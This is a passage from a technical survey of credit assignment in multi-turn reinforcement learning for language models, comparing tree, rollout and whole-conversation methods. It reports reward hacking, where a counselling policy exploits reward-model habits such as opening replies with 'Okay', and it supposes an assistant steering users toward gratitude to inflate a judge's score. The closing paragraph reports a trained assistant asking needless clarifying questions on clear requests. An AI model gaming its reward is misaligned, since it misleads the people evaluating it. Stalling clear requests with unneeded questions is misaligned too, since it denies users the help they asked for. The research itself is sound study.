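*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models. A model wrote several lines of reasoning about a problem, then one or more answers from each. Under the paper's approximation, adding lines of reasoning can't reduce the variance below a certain floor, because each line is still judged only by its own few answers. With *M* answers per line, the variance falls in proportion to 1/*M*. In the experiments, four lines with four answers each matched or slightly beat sixteen lines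 with one answer each, with much less computing.

### Why ranks cannot be passed up a tree

Averaging results works only if they are on the same scale, and sibling ranks are not. A1 and B1 rank first and A2 and B2 rank second, so the replies after A and the replies after B both have an average rank of 1.5. The ranks of *k* siblings run from 1 to *k*, so they always average (*k* + 1)/2, however good the replies are. A third reply to the pasted error message would worsen that branch's average rank to 2, even if it were the best reply in the tree. Using the top rank instead doesn't help, because it is always 1.

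A more complicated formula can't solve the problem either. Suppose we swap the merits in the two later groups, so that A1 and A2 have merits of 4 and 3, and B1 and B2 have merits of 1 and 0. Rankers would still prefer A1 to A2 and B1 to B2 just as often as before, but guessing would now be the better first move, with an average return of 4.5 rather than 0.5. Any rule that calculates the first turn's credit from the later rankings must give the same answer before and after the swap, so it is wrong in at least one case. Knowing the exact gap in merit within each pair wouldn't help, since it is always 1.

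The direct comparison of A with B is therefore the only sibling ranking in the tree that bears on the first choice, and it reflects later results only if the rankers looked ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to training research assistants on preferences at each step. Such preferences can show which search query looks better, but they can't trace a later failure back to an earlier query.

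Comparisons between endings in different branches would supply the missing information. The endings below B score 2, 3, 1 and 2 points higher than those below A. The average, 2, is the correct credit. A reward model's scores could also replace results, but averaging them would carry any error in the offsets into the earlier turn's credit.

OpenAssistant's trees thus have the right shape for credit assignment but lack final results. The volunteers' quality ratings of the last replies could serve as rough substitutes, although a good last reply doesn't always mean the whole conversation went well.

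### Rollouts when a program can check the result

In mathematics, programming and factual search, a program can often check the final answer. Every ending then gets a score on the same scale, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Researchers developed most credit assignment methods for language models on such tasks.

#### Restarting from intermediate points

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses rollouts to assign credit to each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem. After the model writes a full solution, it returns to each step and generates nine rollouts, which are new continuations from that point. The share that reach the correct answer is the estimated value of that point, and a step's credit is the change in value it causes. If three of the nine rollouts starting before a step succeed, and six of the nine starting after it succeed, the step gets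 a credit of 0.33.

These rollouts replace the second network that PPO trains to predict later rewards. To test that network, the researchers generated five possible next steps from the same point and used 256 rollouts to find the best one. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking it, while estimates from nine rollouts usually identified it. This comparison among siblings suggests that a network can predict results fairly well overall but fail to distinguish the options at a branching point.

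With the rollouts, each round of training took up to twice as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But both models needed fewer rounds to match the best accuracy of ordinary PPO, so the larger model reached it in about two-thirds of the time PPO took and the smaller one in about one-third.

Assigning credit to earlier steps is unusually easy in mathematics because no user responds between them. Feeding the text so far back into the model restores nearly all of the relevant state, so the only remaining randomness is in what the model writes.

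#### Training on the whole tree

VinePPO uses its rollouts only to estimate values. Other methods also train on the branches. In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) add branches where the model is least certain what to write next. The value of a step is the share of correct answers below it, and its credit is

(value − average for the whole problem) + (value − value of the parent step)

The second part compares the step with its siblings. The first part also includes how good the position was before the step. That amount is the same for all siblings, so by the earlier proof for policy gradients, it adds noise but doesn't change the average update.

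With a 14-billion-parameter model, TreeRL raised average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks to 44.5 per cent, compared with 41.6 per cent for training on separate attempts. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but TreeRL produced 30 answers per problem instead of 16 because its answers shared beginnings. Training on all 30 took more computation, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain.

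*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two effects. Its method, Tree-GRPO, trains a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The model makes a few complete attempts, then continues from randomly chosen turns in them to new answers. Each attempt's credit is its result minus the average result in its tree, divided by the tree's standard deviation. Turns before a split belong to several attempts, so their positive and negative credits partly cancel, while turns after the split keep the credit of their own branch.

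The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that require several searches. All four versions used about as much text generation and searching as four complete attempts.

| Attempts and comparison | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 31.8% |
| Tree, each result compared with all attempts | 33.8% |
| Tree, each result compared within its tree | Training collapsed |
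| Tree, both comparisons added | 36.8% |

Letting attempts share beginnings added 2 points, and adding the within-tree comparison contributed another 3. The comparison failed on its own because, with only three attempts per tree, the average was too noisy. With seven attempts per tree and twice the budget, it worked on its own and reached 34.6 per cent.

#### Finding branching points afterwards

Some tasks produce branching points without any extra rollouts. An assistant that shops online may reach the same product page in several attempts and take a different action each time. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduces GiGPO, which finds these repeated states after the attempts are complete, groups the actions taken from each state, and compares their later results. *State2State* (2026) explains that GiGPO then adds the credit from this comparison, with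 an adjustable weight, to the credit for the whole attempt.

The method needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) defines this rule as a test of whether the two states mean the same thing. For a web page, the test may be simple. In a chat, the state includes the whole history, so two separate conversations almost never match after the first reply. A developer could use a looser rule, such as grouping all conversations in which the user has pasted an error message. But those users may differ in other ways that affect the result, and the reply would then get credit for those differences.

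*MEDCOAST* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a loose rule of this kind to build trees from separate attempts at medical questions. It merges reasoning steps with similar meanings if the steps before them also match. It scores each step by how many correct answers lie below it and how close the nearest one is, then turns these scores into preferences between siblings and trains a reward model on them.

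Results move up the tree before siblings are compared, the reverse of the order with human rankings, so the sibling preferences already include what happens later. If the scores for A and B were 1.5 and 3.5, the reward model would learn to prefer B with a probability of 0.88. But adding the same constant to every score in a sibling group still wouldn't change the model's loss, and these offsets matter when the researchers use the model to compare complete attempts and search across branches. On familiar multiple-choice datasets, choosing the highest-scoring attempt instead of taking a vote among attempts raised accuracy from 54.9 to 57.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 57.3 to 53.0 per cent for Llama 3.1. The experiment doesn't show how much of either change came from the offsets.

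### Dividing a conversation's result between its turns

A developer with a fixed set of finished conversations can't always generate rollouts, especially if the users were people. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic, a model that scores each turn, on comparisons of whole conversations.

In the main task, an assistant has up to ten rounds to write a short program with a collaborator. The assistant gets only a vague description and has to ask about the details. The collaborator is a language model that can see a correct program. The assistant succeeds only if its final program passes all ten hidden tests.

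The researchers first train the critic on pairs of conversations about the same task, where one result was better than the other, so that its turn scores add up to more for the better conversation. The critic, unlike the assistant, sees the correct program, which helps it tell whether a question concerned a detail that mattered. The assistant then writes 16 possible replies at each turn, and the critic ranks them. The researchers take one reply from the top half and one from the bottom half and train the assistant on the pair with DPO.

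| Training method for Llama 3.1 8B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the correct program | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

SWEET-RL did worse than DPO without the correct program, so the program accounts for SWEET-RL's improvement over DPO. The critic also needs plenty of data, since SWEET-RL still trailed DPO with only 3,000 training conversations.

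Comparing whole conversations determines the difference between their totals, but not how each total is divided between turns. In the example tree, the best conversation after B totals 2 points more than the best one after A, whether the totals are sums of merits or of advantages. But at the first turn, A has the higher merit while B has the higher advantage.

The form of SWEET-RL's critic helps determine how credit is divided between turns. The critic is a language model, and its score, like DPO's implicit reward, comes from the probability of the reply. Probabilities add up to 1, so the critic can't give every reply to the same history a high score. With DPO's own formula, the last-turn scores in the example would again be 0.38 and −0.62 in both branches. The 2-point difference between the best conversations would then have to come from the first turn, where B would correctly score 2 points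 higher than A.

Zhou and colleagues divide each score by the length of the reply, which loosens this constraint. Without this step, the assistant wrote shorter and shorter replies and solved only 3.6 per cent of tasks. They also tried a critic that outputs an ordinary number without this constraint, and the assistant then solved 36.2 per cent. They attribute this drop to poorer generalisation, but less accurate division of credit between turns could also have contributed.

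### Branching a simulated medical interview

*Conversation Forests* (Savage, 2025) applies the branching-point estimate to dialogue. A language model plays a doctor and asks a simulated patient two questions. Another model reads the interview and suggests a diagnosis. A grader gives the diagnosis 1 point if it matches the correct one, half a point if it is related and 0 if it is wrong.

In the branching version, the doctor model writes four possible first questions and four possible second questions after each, which gives 16 endings. The score for a first question is the average score of the four endings that follow from it. Savage compares each question with its siblings and then rescales the credits separately for each turn, because there are more second questions than first ones. The comparison version uses ten separate interviews. Both versions produce 20 questions per case.

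| Doctor model | No further training | Separate interviews | Branching interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 45.5% | 36.2% | 48.8% |

The percentages are shares of the available points. Branching improved both models by 3 to 4 points, but its advantage over separate interviews is less clear. The branching version received 16 graded endings per case, while the separate interviews received 10. For Ministral, most of branching's lead comes from the separate interviews making the model worse.

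Training on branching interviews also led the model to ask more open questions than training on separate ones. Three medical professionals rated questions from 100 test interviews on a scale from 1 (most open) to 5 (narrowest). The average was 2.7 after training on branching interviews and 3.1 after training on separate ones. An open question, such as whether the patient has noticed anything else, may not settle a diagnosis immediately, but it gives the model more to build on in its next question, much as B does in the example tree.

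### The cost of branching at every turn

Savage tested the method only on two-turn interviews and identifies the amount of computation it needs as its main limitation. A full tree with two replies at each of ten turns has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings. If two users also respond to each reply before the last, the tree has more than half a million endings.

Estimating the value of each point in one conversation takes much less work. Nine rollouts from each of ten turns make 90, and those that start late are short. Tree-GRPO also limits the work by branching at only a few random turns. But each rollout still needs someone to play the user, and paying people to do this is expensive.

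Other methods avoid branching by measuring progress within a single attempt. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train models that search for the answers to difficult questions. After each search or page view, a fixed copy of the starting model calculates how probable the correct answer has become. The basic credit for the action is

log(gap before / gap after)

where the gap is roughly the average negative log-probability of the words in the correct answer. Halving the gap earns a credit of 0.69, and an action that adds no useful information earns 0. The credits add up to a total that depends only on the first and last gaps, so needless searches can't increase it. In the full method, an action also shares in the progress of the next few actions, since a search may pay off only when the model opens one of the results.

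This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, from 7.2 to 35.6 per cent. The gain is over the untrained model, so it includes the benefit of both rewarding correct final answers and crediting individual actions.

### Open conversations need a judge

Many conversations have no correct answer to check, so someone has to judge how they went, and a single judgment at the end doesn't show which replies helped. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in emotional-support dialogue. It argues that comparing replies to identical histories isn't practical there, because the assistant's first reply already changes what the user says next, and full conversation trees grow too quickly.

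Their method uses language models as a simulated user and a judge. The judge tracks three kinds of unmet need, and their distance from zero measures how much support the user still needs. A reply's immediate reward is how much it reduces this distance. Its delayed reward is the total reduction from that turn to the end of the conversation.

MICA generates several conversations from the same opening. It compares each delayed reward with those at the same turn number in the other conversations, and each immediate reward with those at all turns. It then divides each difference by the relevant standard deviation and takes a weighted average of the two results.

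Replies with the same turn number are all siblings only at the first turn. The table shows the first comparison applied to the second-turn replies in the example tree, with merits as rewards and without the division.

| Reply | Reward from this turn on | Minus the sibling average | Minus the average for the turn number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| A2 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| B1 | 4 | +0.5 | +2 |
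| B2 | 3 | −0.5 | +1 |

MICA's comparison encourages B2, the worse reply to its history, and discourages A1, the better one. But the gap within each pair is still 1, so the last two columns differ only by a constant offset within each pair. The offset cancels on average if training includes enough conversations, but it adds noise. At the first turn, where all the replies are siblings, the delayed reward correctly favours B.

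The immediate reward creates a different problem because it favours A. In the example, B still gets more credit unless the immediate reward has more than about 71 per cent of the weight. The mixture can reduce noise, but too much weight on immediate progress would make the assistant short-sighted.

On EMPA, a benchmark for emotional support, Qwen3-32B scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 after GRPO with one reward per conversation, and 84.2 after MICA. Another algorithm that used the immediate rewards without MICA's two comparisons reached 78.3. MICA's improvement therefore seems to come partly from judging every turn and partly from how it assigns credit.

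All of these rewards depend on the judge using the same scale in every branch. If the judge overestimates progress whenever a user sounds grateful, the assistant can earn credit for steering the conversation towards gratitude. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the scale more explicit by defining three reference points for each scenario: the user's starting state (scored 0), a realistic good outcome (1) and a clear failure (−1). If a user's distress starts at 75, a good outcome is 30 and the conversation ends at 45, distress has fallen by 30 of the 45 points needed for a good outcome, so the distress score is 0.67. A second score measures the user's trust in the assistant and willingness to engage.

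All branches of a tree start from the same scenario, so their endings share the same reference points, and averaging the endings' scores preserves the differences between branches. The simulator also updates the user's state after every reply, and these changes serve as credit for individual turns. This training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to 22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100. It also improved performance on two other tests of emotional skill, which suggests that the model learned more than how to score well with one simulator.

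However, a language model proposed the reference points, and the simulator only predicts whether a reply helped. Zhang recommends checking such predictions against how conversations actually continue. A developer could branch a small sample of turns, collect several continuations of each sibling, and have people judge the endings. If the simulator gives reply B less credit than its sibling A but conversations usually end better after B, its turn scores miss the replies' later effects.

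## Training a model over several turns

However a developer estimates credit, they must choose what to reward when training a policy on conversations. They can treat every turn as a separate problem and reward each reply only for its own score. They can add up a reward model's scores over the conversation and train the policy to raise the total. Or they can compare whole conversations and reward the policy for producing ones that people, or a language model standing in for them, prefer.

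If rankers judge each reply on its own merits, both turn-by-turn training and adding up the fitted scores favour guessing at a fix (A) in the example tree. Comparing whole conversations favours asking for the error message (B).

### Adding up scores and subtracting the group average

In single-turn training, GRPO cancels a prompt's offset because every reply in the group answers the same history. Developers often extend it to dialogue by treating a whole conversation as one long reply. The policy holds several conversations from the same opening prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average total reward from each conversation's total.

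Suppose the policy produces each of the example tree's four conversations once. The fitted totals average 1 and the true totals average 2.5.

| Conversation | Fitted total | Fitted total minus average | True total | True total minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| A, A2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| B, B1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| B, B2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |

With the fitted scores, training reinforces the two guesses and gives no credit to the conversation that solves the problem best. Subtracting the average doesn't fix this because it changes all four totals by the same amount, while the offset of −3 affects only the two conversations that include the pasted error message.

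The differences in credit at the last turn are still correct, since A1 gets one point more than A2, and B1 one more than B2. The harm is at the first turn, where A gets an average credit of 0.5 and B gets −0.5. With the true merits, A would get −1 and B would get 1.

A value network, like the one in PPO, can't fix this either. Even if it predicted the fitted scores perfectly, it would predict another 0.5 points after either first reply, so training would still credit A with its one-point lead.

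#### A noisy baseline even with correct rewards

As with MICA's averages for each turn number, the group average is a poor baseline after the first turn even when the rewards are correct. It gives A1 less credit than B2, although A1 is the better reply to its history and B2 the worse one. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trace this to the fact that the average estimates the value of the opening prompt only. The resulting error in a later reply's advantage is

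rewards from earlier turns + value of the current history − value of the opening prompt

If the policy picks between siblings at random, the error for A1 is 1 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1, which turns its correct advantage of 0.5 into −0.5. The error for B2 is 0 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, which turns its correct advantage of −0.5 into 0.5.

Mishra and colleagues call this a bias that grows with the number of turns, but a bias in the estimated advantage does not necessarily bias the training. The error is the same for every reply to a given history, so by the earlier proof for policy gradients it cancels out of the average update. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *SocialRL*, a method for training models to negotiate and cooperate in dialogue. They find that, apart from a correction that shrinks as the group grows, the main problem is extra variance. The variance is largest when conversations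 at the same turn are in very different positions, for example when one pair of speakers is close to a compromise and another is recovering from an argument. *SocialRL* therefore uses PPO with a value network.

The whole-conversation version of GRPO also gives every turn the same credit. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which trains a model to clarify ambiguous references, notes that a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get the same advantage. If all four conversations in a group earn the same return, the model learns nothing from them. Equal credit matters more as conversations get longer. Zhang gives the example of an assistant that uses the wrong tool at turn 3, then acts correctly dozens of times, and receives the same penalty for every action.

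#### A counselling assistant

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling assistant in roughly this way. Their reward model is a Bradley-Terry model based on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies to the same conversation. In each conversation, the assistant writes up to four replies to a patient played by another language model, and the reward model scores each reply. Every reply in the conversation then receives the same credit, which is the conversation's average score minus the average for its group.

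The reward model's scores rose throughout training. Performance on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, improved at first and then declined.

This looks like the failure in the example tree, but the same thing happened when the researchers trained one turn at a time, where offsets cancel on average. In that run, the MindEval score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 as the policy picked up habits that the reward model scored too highly, such as starting about 60 per cent of its replies with "Okay". Errors in the gaps between siblings are therefore enough to cause such a decline, and the experiment doesn't show whether offsets made the multi-turn run worse.

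Some of the same habits appeared again in multi-turn training, including asking several questions at once. Baldo and colleagues had thought this training might help, because the reward model would have the history as input and could score repetition lower. Adding a second language model to check for such habits during training and write penalties for them did help. With these penalties, MindEval scores stayed high in both kinds of training.

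### Comparing whole conversations

Having the judge compare whole conversations avoids the problem of adding up offsets. Three well-chosen comparisons, each repeated often enough, connect all four conversations in the tree and leave only one constant free. Each conversation gets a single score, so the constant counts once however many turns there are, and here subtracting the group average does remove it.

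The disadvantage is that each judgement gives less information about any particular reply. If a conversation has ten replies whose quality varies independently and by the same amount, each reply accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the total, and the other nine add noise to any estimate of its quality.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, by Lang and colleagues, tests whether this trade is worthwhile. The earlier argument about clarifying questions comes from the same paper.

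#### A simulated teacher and student

In their main experiment, one language model plays a teacher and another plays a student. The teacher has to explain a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. The student prefers to learn in a particular way, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, and may become anxious, rude or frustrated with other methods. The teacher has to discover this preference during the lesson. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example lessons, and the researchers fine-tuned small T5 language models on them to play the two roles. They then trained only the teacher further.

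Gemini also judged in place of humans. For the multi-turn methods, it compared two complete lessons and chose the better one based on how clear and enthusiastic the teaching was and how comfortable the student felt asking questions.

For the single-turn methods, the researchers generated two replies from the teacher at the same point in a lesson and labelled the pair in one of two ways:

- **Direct labels:** Gemini saw the history and the two replies, and predicted which one "will lead to a better interaction".
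- **Labels after continuation:** The lesson continued from each reply to the end, and Gemini chose the better of the two finished lessons.

Both kinds of label are far-sighted, since one is a forecast and the other depends on what actually followed. The judge never considers only the reply's own merit, so the experiment doesn't test short-sighted sibling rankings.

#### The multi-turn algorithms

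The researchers compared two approaches to learning from whole lessons. Multi-turn RLHF trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs of lessons and gives the teacher one reward at the end of each lesson. A value network predicts how well the lesson will end, which helps assign credit to each turn.

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) uses a preference model that takes two lessons and predicts the probability that the judge would choose the first, rather than assuming that every lesson has a fixed score. The teacher conducts two lessons from the same starting prompt, and the preference model compares them. Training pushes the teacher towards lessons that beat those of its current policy, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy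 beats more than half the time once the penalty is included.

MTPO also puts replies in different branches on a common scale. A reply's value is the chance that the resulting lesson will beat the current policy's lessons, whatever path those took from the opening prompt. In the example tree, MTPO would compare conversations that continue from B with those that continue from A.

A variant called MTPO-τ generates the lessons with a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The researchers suggest that it works better because the blend produces more varied lessons to compare.

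#### Results

The table shows how often lessons from each multi-turn method beat lessons from single-turn RLHF. Flan-T5 XL, a smaller language model, judged the comparisons in the first two columns of results. Gemini Ultra judged those in the last two, where the teacher model came in two sizes.

| Multi-turn method | Against direct labels | Against labels after continuation | Against direct labels, 770 million parameters | Against direct labels, 3 billion parameters |
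|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 60% | 59% | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO | 61% | 60% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MTPO-τ | 65% | 63% | 72% | 95% |

The multi-turn methods won every comparison in the table, but multi-turn RLHF sometimes won by only a small margin. The researchers trained each method three times and compared every run of one method with every run of the other. For multi-turn RLHF, the standard deviation across these pairs of runs was 5 to 6 percentage points.

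The results also depended on the opponent. With Flan-T5 as the judge, multi-turn RLHF beat the fine-tuned starting model 79 per cent of the time, slightly less often than single-turn RLHF did with direct labels (84 per cent) or labels after continuation (80 per cent). With Gemini as the judge, multi-turn RLHF was ahead on this measure as well, by 84 to 79 per cent for the smaller teacher and 90 to 71 per cent for the larger one. The evidence for multi-turn RLHF therefore comes mostly from the larger model, while MTPO-τ did well throughout.

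#### Why the single-turn methods did worse

Lang and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the single-turn reward models may be inaccurate, because it is hard to judge how one reply affects a whole lesson. Second, even accurate labels become outdated, because they depend on how the old policy continued the lesson. Third, a sibling preference compares two replies to the same history but doesn't show how that part of the tree compares with others.

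The experiment can partly test the first explanation, because only the direct labels require a forecast. If forecasting were the main difficulty, labels after continuation should have worked better. The two versions of single-turn RLHF performed almost equally, with the one using direct labels winning 51.5 per cent of the time. But continuing each reply only once or a few times would make the labels noisy, which could have cancelled the benefit of not having to forecast.

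The experiment can't separate the effect of outdated labels from the effect of missing comparisons across the tree, because multi-turn RLHF addresses both. It updates its value estimates as the policy changes, and it learns from lessons that took different paths. The researchers could have isolated the effect of outdated labels by collecting new sibling labels from the current policy during training. Missing comparisons across the tree are a less convincing explanation when the labels come from finished lessons, because those labels already compare what follows in each branch.

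The setting was also narrow. The teacher models were small even for 2024, the student was simulated, and Gemini wrote the example lessons, labelled the training pairs and judged some of the final comparisons. The results show how well each method trained a model to teach in ways Gemini rates highly, which may differ from how well the model would teach a person.

In a second simulation, a car dealer tried to sell a car for as much as possible, and the sale price served as an objective reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price averaged 58.4. MTPO averaged 57.1 when its only feedback during training was which of two conversations was better, and 58.6 when it used a preference model trained on stored comparisons. Multi-turn RLHF with stored comparisons averaged 53.2. At least in this simple task, comparing whole conversations was almost as useful as knowing the price.

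### Recorded histories and the model's own

Turn-by-turn training usually takes its histories from a dataset, where other people or models wrote the assistant's earlier replies. In use, the policy has to continue from its own replies. If every stored conversation in the example tree continued from a guess, the policy would never be trained to answer a pasted error message. It might learn to ask for the message but respond badly once the user pasted it. The reward model would also have no training examples of this situation, so its scores there would be less reliable.

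This mismatch can grow over a conversation. If each reply has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a kind of history that the data don't cover, about 40 per cent of conversations will have reached one after ten replies.

Many tests don't measure how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes static tests from interactive ones. A static test scores the model's next reply to a fixed conversation history. In an interactive test, the reply affects what the user says next, so a poor reply can make the rest of the conversation harder.

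#### REFUEL

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the mismatch with a method called REFUEL. The policy completes a conversation with a simulated user. The researchers then return to a random turn, have the policy write a different reply, and continue the conversation to the end. A reward model scores both finished conversations. As with other comparisons at a branching point, the difference between the scores estimates how much better one reply is than the other.

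REFUEL trains the policy to match this difference. For each reply, it calculates the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's new and old probabilities. The loss is

((log-ratio of first reply − log-ratio of second reply) / η − (score of first conversation − score of second conversation))²

where η controls how far the policy moves. If the first conversation scores 2 points higher and η is 0.1, the loss is zero when the log-ratios differ by 0.2, which means that the odds of the first reply against the second have risen by about 22 per cent. As in DPO, the term that depends only on the shared history cancels, so the method doesn't need a value network.

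Offsets can still affect the difference in scores, because the two conversations end with different histories. Gao and colleagues used ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings as well as comparisons. A reward model trained only on sibling pairs would be riskier.

Their main experiment makes it possible to separate the effect of the histories from the effect of looking ahead. They trained Llama 3 8B in four ways, all with the same type of loss, using conversations of up to five turns in which Llama 3.1 70B played the user. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's, using 500 test prompts as starting points. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won.

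| Histories in training | What the reward covers | First turn | Fifth turn | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last reply | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Recorded | Rest of the conversation | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Model's own | Last reply | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Model's own | Rest of the conversation (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Using the model's own histories and rewarding the rest of the conversation each added 2 to 3 points on average. With 500 prompts, the result at any one turn has a standard error of about 2 points, so the experiment can't show which change matters more. But the 10-point difference between the first and last rows at the fifth turn is too large to be mostly chance. Training on the last reply to recorded histories gave the best result at the first turn and the worst at the fifth.

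REFUEL's model also did better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B at the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model had a higher average over the whole conversation (61.2 per cent).

Generating new histories creates a different mismatch, because a simulated user may not behave like a real one. For example, a simulator that always supplies the requested information would make clarifying questions look more useful than they are.

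### Looking a few turns ahead

Continuing every conversation to the end takes a lot of computation, so in *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) stop after a few turns. They argue that high scores at each turn don't guarantee a good conversation, just as a well-written introduction and conclusion don't guarantee a coherent article.

To score a reply, the researchers have GPT-4o mini play the user and continue the conversation for a limited number of turns. The reward for that conversation combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant is. In one version of the method, they rank several replies to the same history by this reward and train on the resulting pairs with DPO. The training data are still sibling pairs, but the labels take account of the simulated later turns.

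The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to help with documents, programs and mathematics. They compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask follow-up questions. BLEU measures how closely a document matches a target text.

| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Programs that passed | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Instructed to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
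| CollabLLM, trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and the lead in mathematics over the instructed model comes from only eight of 200 problems. A further experiment on documents kept the same three measures and varied only how many future turns the reward considered. Rewards that considered no future turns did worse than those based on one to three. Looking two turns ahead offered a good balance between performance and computation.

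Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people to write a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. People's ratings of the original model fell late in the conversation, while those of CollabLLM rose. A model trained with a simulated user can therefore help real people. But the study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

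#### Teaching the reward model about several turns

MUSIC, which adds artificial whole-conversation comparisons to ordinary preference data, changes the reward model instead of the policy's training. Li and colleagues tested it by choosing the best of two, four or eight replies at each turn, and its advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. The extra data also raised accuracy on the single-reply comparisons in RewardBench from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent, with the largest gain in reasoning (78.6 to 82.5 per cent).

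Both tests compare only siblings, so they don't show whether it makes sense to add up the reward model's scores over a conversation. The researchers also didn't train a policy with the reward model.

SocialRL bases its reward for each turn on more explicit judgements. After each reply, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the speaker's goal and attention to the relationship. The share of criteria that the reply meets becomes its score for that quality. The weights of the qualities change during the conversation, with more emphasis on rapport at the beginning and on the goal in the middle. At the last turn, the reward also includes a score for the outcome.

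Unlike sibling rankings, these scores have a fixed zero and maximum. But the judge writes new criteria for every reply, and those criteria may be stricter in some situations than in others. If so, the scores contain offsets again, and adding up the scores can favour conversations with easier criteria.

### When one turn at a time is enough

Turn-by-turn training is reasonable when the assistant's reply has little effect on later turns. Suppose a user asks for a recipe and then for help with an unrelated letter. The assistant can help with the letter equally well after either recipe, so the better recipe is also better for the conversation. Even a noticeable effect on later turns may not change which reply is better overall. In the example tree, A leads by 1 point in merit, so judging the replies on their own merit would still pick the better one overall if B's advantage in later turns were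 less than 1 point.

Gao and colleagues ran a second experiment close to this situation, fixing the user's questions in advance so that the assistant's replies couldn't influence them. On Anthropic's dialogues, training only the last reply to recorded histories gave a win rate of 79.6 per cent, not far below REFUEL's 82.8. The difference was larger on UltraInteract, a dataset with more complex reasoning tasks, where training only the last reply gave 70.4 per cent and REFUEL 79.6. In those tasks, the assistant still had to build on its own earlier answers, even though the questions didn't change.

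Looking ahead did not always help in this experiment. When the researchers combined rewards for the rest of the conversation with recorded histories, the win rate on UltraInteract was only 34.4 per cent.

Turn-by-turn training also gets more feedback from the same amount of generated text. In 16 conversations of five turns, the policy writes 80 replies and a simulated user writes 64 messages after the opening prompts, but whole-conversation training gets only 16 rewards from them. A developer could instead have the policy answer five stored histories 16 times each, which gives 80 rewards for 80 replies without a simulated user whose mistakes could affect the training. Methods that add a value network need more memory, which is why Gao and colleagues left PPO out of their comparison.

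SocialRL's results suggest that frequent feedback can matter more than optimising the whole conversation. SocialRL compared several ways of training Qwen2.5 7B to pursue goals in simulated social situations and measured how far the model achieved those goals, averaged over four conversation partners.

| Training method | Reward | Goal achievement |
|---|---|---|
| ArCHer | Final outcome, over several turns | 41.6% |
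| Sotopia-RL | Each reply separately | 48.6% |
| SocialRL | Each reply and the final outcome, over several turns | 52.3% |

Training each reply separately did better than multi-turn training on only the final outcome, and combining the two kinds of reward did best. The methods differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of frequent feedback. Language models also judged how far the policy had achieved its goals.

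Training for later turns can also make an assistant worse at simple requests. Wu and colleagues trained a version of CollabLLM on programming, then tested it without further training on questions that were either ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90 to 72 per cent.
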